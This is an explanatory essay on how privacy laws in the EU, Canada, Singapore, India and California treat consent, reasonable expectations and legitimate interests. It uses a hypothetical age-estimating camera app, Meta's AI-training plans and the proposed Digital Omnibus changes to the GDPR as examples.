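The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted its final guidance on this ground on 10 November 2026. *Guidelines 1/2024* (EDPB, 2026) sets out three conditions that a company must check before it starts. The company must be pursuing a legitimate interest, it must need the data for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not take precedence.

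An interest is broader than a purpose. PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest*, a report on regulators' decisions, quotes the European Data Protection Board's definition of a purpose as "the specific reason why the data are processed". An interest is what the company or someone else stands to gain. For example, a company may have an interest in promoting its products and use people's data for the purpose of sending them marketing. PPC Land reports that companies repeatedly confused interests with purposes.

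The camera app's company has an interest in keeping its service safe, and its teenage users have an interest in strangers not contacting them. Both interests are probably legitimate. But the company should avoid claiming that it acts for society at large, because the EDPB, in its 2024 draft of the guidelines, distinguished the interests of specific people from the general public interest, which mainly falls under other legal grounds.

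A company doesn't need data just because the data is useful. If it could reasonably protect teenagers just as well in a less intrusive way, the estimate isn't necessary. It might be enough to check only accounts that already show signs of belonging to a child, or to run the model once instead of every time the camera opens. The interviewee who remembered using his phone in the shower would have a good argument that running it every time is more intrusive than necessary.

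The company then has to weigh its interest against the effect on users. The factors listed in the 2024 draft included the kind of data, the context, the consequences, people's reasonable expectations and emotional effects, such as feeling constantly watched. The draft also warned companies not to assume that everyone affected has the same interests when this is unlikely. A survey in which most users approved of the estimate therefore wouldn't be enough to dismiss the objection from the parent of a non-binary child.

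The final guidelines are more favorable to companies than the draft. Wery (2026), in *Intérêt légitime et RGPD*, notes that they give more recognition to commercial interests and require companies to count the benefits of using the data. They also let companies count in their favor safeguards that the GDPR already requires, while the draft gave credit only for measures that went further. Wery thinks it remains unclear how far a regulator may replace a company's reasonable judgment with its own.

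A user doesn't have to agree to any of this, or even understand it. But the company must tell her which interests it is pursuing, and Article 21 of the GDPR gives her a right to object. A company that relies on legitimate interests without disclosing the estimate is misusing that legal basis.

### A legal duty to protect children

When the company uses personal data to protect teenagers, it may be able to rely on a legal duty instead of its own interests. Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, requires platforms that are accessible to minors to keep them safe. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) accept that this duty can be a legal ground for using personal data if the use is necessary and proportionate. Users' expectations are not a separate condition for this ground.

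Under the same guidelines, platforms should avoid age checks that reveal exactly who someone is, and Article 28 alone doesn't entitle them to estimate people's ages and store the results permanently. Article 28 also says that platforms don't have to process extra data to find out whether a user is a minor, so a company can hardly claim that the law forced it to scan every face.

Another EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, generally requires consent before a company reads information stored on someone's phone, unless reading it is strictly necessary for a service the person asked for. If this requirement covers the camera's frames, the company could need consent even for a purpose that meets every GDPR requirement.

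### The ruling against Meta

The best-known decision on reasonable expectations concerns Facebook. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered the company to stop combining Facebook users' data with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps unless users consented. Facebook, now called Meta, challenged the order, and a German court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), how the GDPR applied.

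In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (Case C-252/21, July 2023), the CJEU accepted that marketing can be a legitimate interest, as recital 47 of the GDPR states. But it held that although Facebook is free, its users "cannot reasonably expect" Meta to use their data for personalised advertising without their consent. Their interests therefore overrode Meta's interest in the advertising that pays for the network.

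The court gave weight to the scale of the tracking. Meta could follow much of what its users did online, which might make them feel that their private lives were being continuously monitored. The court also doubted that Meta's wish to improve its products could justify the tracking, particularly when the user was a child.

DLA Piper's *CJEU's landmark decision in Meta vs Bundeskartellamt* (2023) says the ruling places "strict limitations" on how social media platforms use people's data for personalisation. Meta could still ask for consent, but users had to be able to refuse without losing the service. If necessary, the company could charge an appropriate fee for an equivalent version without the tracking. Later that year, Meta began asking European users to either accept personalised adverts or pay for a subscription.

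In Schumann and colleagues' German experiments, visitors to a free website were more willing to help with ad targeting when they read that adverts paid for the site. The CJEU did not accept this exchange as a substitute for Meta asking users for consent. The findings are compatible because the visitors were deciding whether to volunteer information, whereas Meta had been taking users' information without asking.

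### But people do expect it

People do expect personalised adverts on a free social network, which is a problem for the ruling. Most of the Google users in Farke and colleagues' survey assumed that targeted advertising was one reason the company collected their data. The survey covered American users of Google, but most Europeans probably also realised that Facebook did not show everybody the same adverts.

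Perhaps the court meant that users don't predict how far the tracking goes. Someone might expect Facebook to use the pages she likes, but not her visits to a pharmacy's website. The dispute was about data from outside Facebook, which gives this reading some support, but the court's wording refers to personalised advertising generally. Turow and colleagues also found that many people already suspect worse than the truth, such as that some platforms listen to them through their phones, so Meta would have had a good case if suspecting the tracking counted as expecting it.

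Or the court may have meant that people can expect companies to obey the law, and that the law requires consent. That reasoning would be circular, because the test is supposed to decide whether the law requires consent.

The most plausible reading is that the expectation is at least partly normative, meaning it concerns what users are entitled to expect from a social network, regardless of what they think it will do. Similarly, a tenant can reasonably expect her landlord to stay out while she is away, even if she is certain that he will let himself in.

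This makes the ruling coherent, but it also makes expectations less useful as a separate step in the balancing. A judge who must first decide what users are entitled to has done much of the balancing before considering their expectations. Expectations add more to the test when judges and regulators look to facts about the setting. In the EDPB's 2024 draft, these included the relationship between the company and the person, the kind of service, and the characteristics of the average person whose data the company uses.

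What people would predict still matters, mostly as evidence against the company. If almost nobody would guess that an app estimates ages when the camera opens, that is a good reason to think they can't reasonably expect it, even if they would like the purpose. If everybody would guess it, that answers only the objection that people couldn't have predicted it. The draft treated privacy notices similarly. Failing to inform people can make a practice more surprising, but informing them isn't enough to make it reasonably expected.

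### Canada's reasonable person

The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) is Canada's main privacy law for businesses. Under section 6.1, consent is valid only if the people an organisation deals with can reasonably be expected to understand the nature, purpose and consequences of what they are agreeing to.

The test concerns a typical user, so if the camera app explains its purpose in jargon that ordinary users wouldn't understand, even the consent of a privacy lawyer who does understand it may be invalid. Millum and Bromwich discuss Miguel, a patient who already knew about the risk his doctor hid. On their account of his case, the lawyer's own knowledge would affect whether the consent is valid.

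The law also allows implied consent, generally for less sensitive information, and whether it applies depends partly on what people would reasonably expect. In the law's examples, a magazine subscriber should expect a letter about renewing, but a patient wouldn't expect a doctor to pass her details to a company that sells healthcare products. Even with consent, section 5(3) limits organisations to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

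Canada's Privacy Commissioner has spent years trying to enforce these rules against Facebook. The dispute concerns an app called "thisisyourdigitallife", which presented itself as a personality quiz and also collected data about its users' friends. According to CIPPIC (2026), a Canadian internet law clinic that took part in the case, 272 Canadians installed the app, but Facebook may have disclosed the data of more than 600,000. The British firm Cambridge Analytica used data from the app to target political advertising.

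Facebook argued that users had agreed to its terms. Mondaq's *Facebook Federal Court of Appeal clarifies requirements for consent under PIPEDA* reports that the terms of service ran to about 4,500 words and the data policy to about 9,100. A trial judge dismissed the Commissioner's case in 2023, partly because neither users nor experts had given evidence about what people would have understood.

The Federal Court of Appeal's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada v. Facebook, Inc* (2024) reversed that decision and found that Facebook had not obtained meaningful consent. The friends had no real chance to agree to a quiz they hadn't installed. Despite the missing evidence, the court didn't need to hear from users. In a passage quoted by privacylawyer.ca (2024), it adopted an earlier description of the reasonable person's view as a standard that courts construct, "not an actuality that can be empirically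 verified".

That explains where the standard comes from more openly than the Meta ruling does. It seems right that Facebook couldn't win by finding a few users who said they had understood everything. But whether ordinary people can understand a 9,100-word policy is partly a factual question, and experiments could help a judge who has read far more contracts than most Facebook users. The court held that such evidence wasn't necessary, but it didn't say the evidence would be worthless.

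The ruling may not be final. The Supreme Court of Canada heard Facebook's appeal on 19 March 2026 and reserved its decision, according to the docket for *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada*. The Supreme Court had not published a decision as of September 2026, and the appeal court has suspended its own order in the meantime.

The law firm Davies says one lesson of the 2024 ruling is that long policies with vague wording and mundane examples may not be enough. Another firm, Cassels, says that clicking a button to accept the terms may not amount to meaningful consent in some cases. Both points would apply to a camera app that mentioned "demographic classification" in its privacy policy without explaining it.

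Canada also had a case much like the camera app. In 2020, the federal Privacy Commissioner and two provincial commissioners reported on Cadillac Fairview, a property company that had put cameras inside the electronic directories at shopping malls. Software used the pictures to estimate shoppers' ages and genders. The company pointed to stickers on the mall doors that referred people to its privacy policy. The commissioners concluded that it had no valid consent, because shoppers wouldn't reasonably expect a mall directory to analyse their faces.

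Shoppers have had less success in court. Bennett Jones' *Courts Continue Close Scrutiny of Privacy Class Actions* (2026) reports that a judge in British Columbia refused to let a class action over the directories go ahead. The problems included how to identify the class members and whether their claims had enough in common, so the refusal didn't establish that the analysis was lawful.

### Singapore and silence after a notice

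Since 2021, Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act has allowed *deemed consent by notification*. Under section 15A, a company must first assess whether its plan is likely to harm people, and take reasonable steps to reduce any harm it finds. It must then take reasonable steps to tell them what it intends to do with their data and why, how they can refuse, and the deadline for refusing. The law treats anyone who doesn't refuse by the deadline as having consented, though they can still withdraw later.

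Singapore's rule resembles Simmons's board meeting, in which silence counts as agreement because everyone knows they can object. But Simmons requires the person to know, whereas Singapore requires only that the company make a reasonable effort to tell her. Someone who swipes the message away unread could therefore "consent" to something she has never heard of. That will probably happen often, since most people in Berke and Johnson's experiment couldn't say what reason, if any, a permission request had just given them.

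The harm assessment makes up for some of this by protecting people who don't read notices. Companies also can't use the rule to send direct marketing messages. If the camera app's company wanted to protect teenagers, it could show its message, wait a reasonable time and then start making estimates, provided it had dealt with likely harms such as wrongly restricting adults' accounts. It couldn't use the rule to justify estimates it had already made in secret.

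### India and data that people volunteer

Section 7(a) of India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets a company use data without formally requesting consent if a person has voluntarily provided it for a specified purpose and hasn't objected. The provision takes effect in May 2027, under the timetable the government published in November 2025.

The Act uses the example of a woman who buys something at a pharmacy, gives her phone number and asks for a receipt by text message. The pharmacy may use her number to send the receipt. Making her tick a consent box as well would be unnecessary, since she has already asked for the message.

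Here a shared understanding of the purpose replaces formal consent, but only if the person also does something that shows she is volunteering the data. If the camera app's user chooses a filter called "How old do I look?" and points the camera at herself, she has probably volunteered her face for an age estimate. If she opens the camera to film her dog, she hasn't, even if she fully understands what else the app is doing.

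When a company in India does ask for consent, purpose also limits what that consent covers. In another of the Act's examples, a medical app asks a user for permission to use her data for online consultations and to read her contact list, and she agrees to both. Because the app doesn't need her contacts for consultations, the Act doesn't extend her consent to them, though many philosophers would say she had consented to both.

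### California and expectation in place of consent

California gives consumers' expectations the largest role. Businesses there don't generally need consent to collect personal information from adults, although they must tell people about it. Section 7002 of the state's privacy regulations requires the purpose to be consistent with consumers' reasonable expectations, or compatible with the context in which the business collected the information. The collection must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate. If a purpose doesn't meet these requirements, the business needs consent.

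The regulation bases consumers' expectations on:

- their relationship with the business
- the type, nature and amount of information
- where the information comes from and how the business collects or uses it
- how specific, prominent and clear the business's disclosures are
- how obvious it is that other companies are involved

Suppose a messaging app requests a user's contact list so that she can call a friend. Under the regulation, she would be expected to think that the app will use the list to connect that call. The request gives her no reason to expect the app to advertise to her contacts.

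Disclosing a use of data doesn't always make it lawful, because disclosure is only one of the factors considered. In July 2025, California's attorney general announced a $1.55 million settlement with Healthline, a health information website. He alleged, among other things, that Healthline had gone beyond the purposes readers could expect by sharing with advertisers article titles that suggested a reader had a particular illness.

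The outcome for the camera app could depend on its disclosures. A short message when the camera opens would do much more than a line deep in the privacy policy to help the company argue that users expect an age check. People who open a camera to film are unlikely to expect their faces to determine which adverts they see.

### The camera app under each law

The table shows what the company would probably need for an adult user, if it wants to run the estimate whenever the camera opens.

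| Law | What understanding the purpose does | Estimate to protect teenagers | Estimate for advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Necessary for consent; reasonable expectations also count towards legitimate interests | Possibly no consent, if the estimate is necessary, proportionate and open, and the ePrivacy rule doesn't require it | Consent |
| Canada | Consent is valid only if typical users would understand | Consent, perhaps implied if the app makes the check obvious | Consent, after a clear explanation |
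| Singapore | A clear notice and a chance to refuse can stand in for a "yes" | A notice, a harm assessment and time to object | Consent is safest; the notice rule excludes marketing messages |
| India | Can replace formal consent when the person volunteers data for that purpose | Consent or another legal ground, because she opened the camera to film | Consent |
| California | Can make consent unnecessary | Clear disclosure, if the check then fits what users reasonably expect | Probably consent, because people don't open a camera to receive adverts |

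Face filters would be easier to justify under almost all privacy laws, because a user who picks one has asked for a feature that needs to analyze her face, although it may not need her age. The company could still use the measurements only to apply the filter, since needing them for that wouldn't justify keeping them.

It doesn't help a company much in any of these places if a user silently guesses the purpose and doesn't mind. California comes closest, but the test there is what consumers can reasonably expect, and one user's acceptance doesn't establish that.

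### Can a company make a practice legal by making it familiar?

If the law permits what people expect, companies have an incentive to continue an unpopular practice until people get used to it. The first camera app to estimate ages in secret might break the rule, but a later one could argue that every camera app does it and no reasonable person would be surprised.

Owners of smart home devices sometimes called data practices "expected" because they saw them as unavoidable. A law that treated that kind of expectation as reasonable would reward the companies that had done most to make their practices seem unavoidable.

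In Smith v. Maryland (1979), a case about police surveillance, the US Supreme Court considered what would happen if the government announced on national television that it would enter homes without warrants. People might then stop expecting privacy at home. The court said that in such a case judges would have to ask what people ought to be able to expect.

This is also the best defence of privacy law. Personalised advertising was very familiar by 2023, but the CJEU still held that Facebook's users couldn't reasonably expect it without their consent. Hogan Lovells' *New rigorous but practical EDPB guidelines on legitimate interest open for consultation* notes that the EDPB's 2024 draft also distinguished people's reasonable expectations from common industry practice. Under that approach, a company can't show that people reasonably expect a practice just by showing that it is common in its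 industry.

People's expectations may also be harder to change than the objection implies. For *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, Kugler and Strahilevitz (2017) surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to search a phone. People who had heard about the ruling expected slightly more privacy straight afterwards, but the change had disappeared a year later. However, people notice a single court decision much less than an app they use every day, so companies could still change expectations even if court rulings don't have a lasting effect.

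If "reasonable" means what a judge thinks people are entitled to expect, companies and users cannot find out what the law permits by asking what people do expect. Judges also use the same apps as everyone else, and a practice that shocks them in 2026 may seem ordinary to their successors.

Familiarity can also reflect real acceptance. People may have found it strange when phones first showed who was calling, then come to like it. It would be odd for the law to treat every new use of data as an intrusion forever. A better test is how people got used to the practice. If they knew about it, could easily refuse and mostly didn't, their expectation is some evidence that the practice is reasonable. If they learned about it years later and had no way to stop it, their expectation is mainly evidence that the company started before they could object.

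The California and Singapore rules are more vulnerable to this problem than the EU's because a company can strengthen its legal position under them by announcing its plans. Singapore limits this by requiring companies to give people a chance to refuse, and California by requiring the collection to be necessary and proportionate. These conditions matter because they don't weaken as people get used to a practice. For example, if the app doesn't need an age estimate, collecting one is still unnecessary after ten years.

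## What if the purpose is training general AI models?

You can guess why a ride-hailing app requests your location before you read its explanation, because a driver has to find you. But if a social media company says it will use your old posts to train AI, you still don't know much about what the posts are for, even if the company is telling the truth.

Training an AI model means giving it a huge set of examples, such as sentences or pictures, and adjusting the numbers inside it so that it gets better at producing similar sentences or pictures. A post about someone's holiday might change billions of these numbers slightly. A *general* model, such as the ones behind chatbots, can then do many tasks unrelated to holidays.

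### Why this purpose is hard to picture

Unlike "finding you a driver", "training AI" names a process rather than a result. If a shop asked for your address "for data entry", you would still want to know whether it was going to send you a sofa or a catalogue. Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda* quotes a European Commission passage that lists training, testing and validation as phases in which AI uses personal data, and adds that the model may retain some of the data. People can't learn from this description what the finished model will do.

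Even the company training a general AI model may not know what people will use it for. The company behind the camera app at least knew why it wanted to estimate people's ages, even if it kept quiet about the reason. One customer might use a general model for homework and another for an advertising campaign, and nobody can list every use in advance. The company can therefore be completely honest about its purpose and still leave users to imagine almost anything.

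People have also usually shared the data for another purpose. Someone who posted her wedding pictures in 2012 wanted her friends to see them, and almost certainly didn't expect them to be used to train chatbots.

| | Location for a ride | Old public posts for AI training |
|---|---|---|
| When you gave the data | Just now, for this ride | Perhaps years ago, for friends or followers |
| What the company does with it | Sends a driver to you | Adjusts a model |
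| What you get | A car | Perhaps a better chatbot, if you use one |
| How you can tell whether it worked | The car arrives | You can't |
| What happens if you change your mind | You can turn location off | The company can leave your posts out next time, but can't easily remove their effect on a trained model |

Consent to AI training is still possible. Millum and Bromwich point out that you can lend someone your car without knowing why they need it, and a user could similarly let a company train a model for whatever uses it likes. But she would have to understand that her permission was this broad, and a request "to improve our AI" suggests something narrower. The comparison is also limited because people who lend a car expect it back, and a user may not be able to withdraw her data once a model has been trained on it.

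### What did Meta tell its European users?

Meta argues that its legitimate interests allow it to train AI on Europeans' public posts, as Euronews' *Most Europeans don't trust Big Tech with their data* (2026) reports. Meta planned to start in June 2024 but paused at the request of the Irish regulator, which supervises it in the EU. In April 2025 it announced that it would go ahead, and later set the start date for 27 May. It would use adults' public posts and comments on Facebook and Instagram and their conversations with its chatbot, but not private messages between friends.

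Meta told users about this in its apps and by email. It explained which data it would use to develop and improve its AI, and linked to a form where people could object without giving a reason.

A user who read the notice carefully would have known that Meta was going to use her public posts and that she could stop it, which is much more than TikTok's users knew about the age estimate. She would probably have pictured a chatbot, since Meta was introducing one in Europe at the time. But she wouldn't have known what else Meta might build with the model in a few years, or how likely the model was to repeat a detail from one of her posts to someone else.

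She could also have formed false beliefs. She might have thought that Meta's employees would read her posts one by one, or that deleting a post would remove it from a model Meta had already trained. If she objected, she might have assumed that Meta would no longer use anything about her, but Meta warned that it might still use information about people who objected, for example if they appeared in a picture that somebody else had posted publicly.

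Suppose she read the notice and did nothing. Meta was relying on legitimate interests, so it did not claim that she had consented. Her silence was still closer to tacit consent than the camera app user's, because Meta told her what it planned, gave her time to object and made objecting fairly easy. But Simmons also requires her to know that the situation calls for her consent, and Meta could hardly have told her that while saying it didn't need consent. Anyone who missed the email, or who appeared in a friend's pictures without having an account, did even less to give permission.

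### The Cologne ruling

A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sought an urgent order to stop Meta's training. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused the request on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start.

The court accepted that training AI was a legitimate purpose and that Meta had no less intrusive way to achieve it equally well. It also found that Meta's interest outweighed users' interests. Meta was using only posts already public, which search engines could also find. It had taken steps to make people harder to identify in the training data, and users could keep their posts out by objecting or making them private.

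On this reasoning, users need to understand the notice well enough to object, but they don't need to be able to picture what Meta will do with the model. That is a sensible standard for someone who knows she dislikes the whole idea. It works less well for someone who would be happy for her posts to improve translation into Estonian but not to help Meta sell adverts, because the form didn't let her object to only one of those uses.

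The argument that the posts are already public is also weaker than it looks. Nissenbaum distinguishes being visible to passers-by in a public place from being recorded by a camera there, and the same distinction applies to posts. People can know that strangers might read a post and still not expect a company to train a model on everything they have ever posted publicly.

The ruling can probably be reconciled with the CJEU's 2023 decision against Meta, because that case concerned Meta tracking people across the internet to personalise adverts, while this one concerned posts that users had chosen to make public. But the Cologne court was deciding an urgent application, so its assessment was only provisional. Another court could disagree after a full hearing.

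### The plan to put AI training into the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of changes to EU law called the Digital Omnibus. One change would add an Article 88c on AI to the GDPR. *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reproduces the proposed text.

Article 88c says that companies may rely on legitimate interests when they need personal data to develop or operate AI. This wouldn't apply if another law explicitly requires consent, or if people's interests and rights override the company's, particularly if those people are children. The company would also have to:

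- use as little personal data as it can when choosing sources, training and testing
- stop the model from disclosing personal data that it has retained
- tell people more about what it is doing
- give them an unconditional right to object

(The Commission's text actually asks companies to protect against "non-disclosure" of retained data, presumably by mistake.)

An unconditional right to object would let a person object simply because she doesn't like the idea of her data being used to train AI. Under the GDPR's ordinary right to object, she generally has to give reasons related to her own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds to continue.

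Another provision would require companies to try to keep sensitive data, such as health information, out of their training data and to remove any they found. If removing it took disproportionate effort, they could leave it in but would have to stop the model from using it in its answers.

### Would it change anything?

Supporters say that companies need clearer rules. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, counts Article 88c as a gain because it would remove legal uncertainty that has held back AI development in Europe. It would also confirm that companies can train models on a large scale without relying on consent. Thomas Byrne, Ireland's minister for European affairs, made a broader case for the package, saying that it would reduce companies' costs and help them compete and innovate (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize negotiating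 stance on Digital Omnibus*).

The EU's privacy regulators doubt that the law needs much clarifying. They said in 2024 that companies could rely on legitimate interests for AI models, so they wrote in a joint opinion that the proposed Article 88c "does not appear necessary" (quoted in PPC Land's *Europe's privacy watchdogs reject Commission's plan to narrow GDPR protections*). If lawmakers keep the article, the regulators want it to refer explicitly to the three conditions for legitimate interests. *Digital Omnibus*, by the privacy group noyb, notes that the regulators did not strictly oppose the idea but thought the article would leave many of the important questions open.

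Regulators' opinions don't bind the courts, so a company planning to spend billions on a model might well prefer a statute that recognizes AI training as a possible legitimate interest. But few regulators dispute that it can be one. A company mostly needs to know whether its interest outweighs those of the people whose data it wants, and Article 88c would still leave it to work that out case by case.

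EDRi's main worry is that the article would make the large-scale reuse of data for AI seem legitimate in itself. The GDPR doesn't otherwise have special rules for particular technologies, and EDRi wants to keep it that way. If lawmakers adopt the article, EDRi wants them to state that it creates no presumption in companies' favour. This seems reasonable, and supporters who only want to clarify the existing law should find it easy to accept.

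A separate part of the package could weaken the link between data and its original purpose even further. Purpose limitation applies even if a company has a legal ground for using old posts, but the GDPR already relaxes it for scientific research. The Commission's proposal would make clear that researchers don't need to do the usual compatibility test, and would define research to include work that also serves a commercial interest. EDRi fears that companies could then pass off commercial AI development as research.

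### What the governments agreed

The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, has changed its position on Article 88c. In April 2026 its presidency suggested dropping the article. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that the article would add no legal certainty, since regulators had already confirmed that companies could use this ground. The presidency also thought companies might struggle to honour an unconditional right to object, partly for technical reasons.

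By October the article was back as Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that companies would not need consent but would still have to weigh their interests against other people's. The ordinary right to object would apply to any use of personal data for AI, whatever legal ground the company relied on. Sensitive data could be in the training data only incidentally, and companies would have to delete any they found unless this was technically impossible. This is stricter than the Commission's version.

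noyb's *AI* (2026) reads the same text very differently. It says that companies' interests in AI would automatically override people's rights. The Council added references to existing GDPR rules, including the ordinary right to object, but noyb points out that these rules would apply anyway. It also objects that the rule would cover things people wrote in chats or on social media decades ago, and people who have never been customers of an AI company.

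"Automatically" looks like an exaggeration if, as Cornelißen says, the balancing test remains. But noyb is right that a reference to the ordinary right to object adds little. That right is also weaker than the Commission's unconditional one. Under the Council's version, a company like Meta could choose to accept every objection, even one given without a reason, but the law wouldn't necessarily require it to. Many users would find it hard to explain how a general model affects their particular situation, since they can't know everything it will do.

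The Council announced its position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, although noyb lists Germany among the supporters. According to Cornelißen, Germany's main complaint was about trade secrets, so its vote wasn't mainly a protest against AI training.

As of December 2026, none of this is law. The European Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal, and Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. In October, Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the two camps in Parliament were still far apart. Once Parliament has a position, it has to agree on a final text with the Council. Meanwhile, Meta and other companies rely on the existing law.

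### Do people object to the training or to not being asked?

Most Europeans seem to dislike what the proposal would allow. A YouGov poll published on 2 December 2026 covered France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Poland and Spain. In each country, between 73% and 87% of people opposed technology companies using personal data to train AI without asking first, even if people could opt out later. Palstra (2026), in *YouGov poll shows overwhelming majority of Europeans do not want Big Tech*, also reports that between 52% and 72% did not trust companies such as Meta and Google to protect their data when developing AI.

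YouGov surveyed just over 1,000 adults online in each country between 11 and 18 November. Majorities this large can't be due to chance. But the campaign group People vs Big Tech commissioned the poll and published it on the day it protested against the proposal in Brussels with EDRi, noyb and another group. The group's announcement summarises the main question without quoting it, and the full tables are available only on request. The exact wording could matter a lot, since people may react differently to "your public posts" and "your personal data".

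The summary also combines possible objections to training AI, to the companies doing it and to the lack of permission. Someone who loves chatbots but wants companies to ask first would give the same answer as someone who wants nothing to do with AI. Most people in Turow and colleagues' surveys also rejected secret data collection in exchange for a discount, and that question didn't mention AI. Many people in the YouGov poll may therefore have been objecting mainly to not being asked.

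The poll is evidence against the idea that a later opt-out satisfies most people. It can't show whether the opt-out made the practice more acceptable, because nobody answered the same question without the opt-out. Objecting takes effort, so receiving few objections doesn't show that a company's users approve.

The poll also can't show whether understanding the purpose would change people's minds. Everybody read that the purpose was to train AI, but nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone explained to them what training involves or what the model would do. Some people may have opposed it because they imagined a chatbot repeating their messages to strangers. An explanation might reassure them, but it could equally alarm people who didn't know that a model can retain personal data.

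An experiment could separate these reactions. Everyone would read about the same company using the same public posts to train a model, but for different purposes:

- to help doctors spot diseases
- to detect scams
- to improve the company's chatbot
- to target adverts
- for any use that the company or its customers might find later

Half of each group would read that the company asks first, and the other half would read that people can opt out later. Some participants would also read a short explanation of training and answer questions to check that they understood it. With just under 300 people in each of two groups, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in opposition from 80% to 70%, so YouGov could have compared three purposes in each country with the people it surveyed.

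The medical purpose would probably be the most popular, going by the surveys on health research. CERRE argues that people and AI developers share an interest in some kinds of work, such as reducing bias or supporting more languages, and that the law should distinguish these from cases where their interests conflict.

A company can use that distinction for a model that only reads medical scans. It can't honestly use it for a general model, because the training that helps the model explain a diagnosis also helps it write adverts. The last purpose on the list describes a general model most accurately, and people's approval of training for medicine doesn't mean they approve of that purpose.
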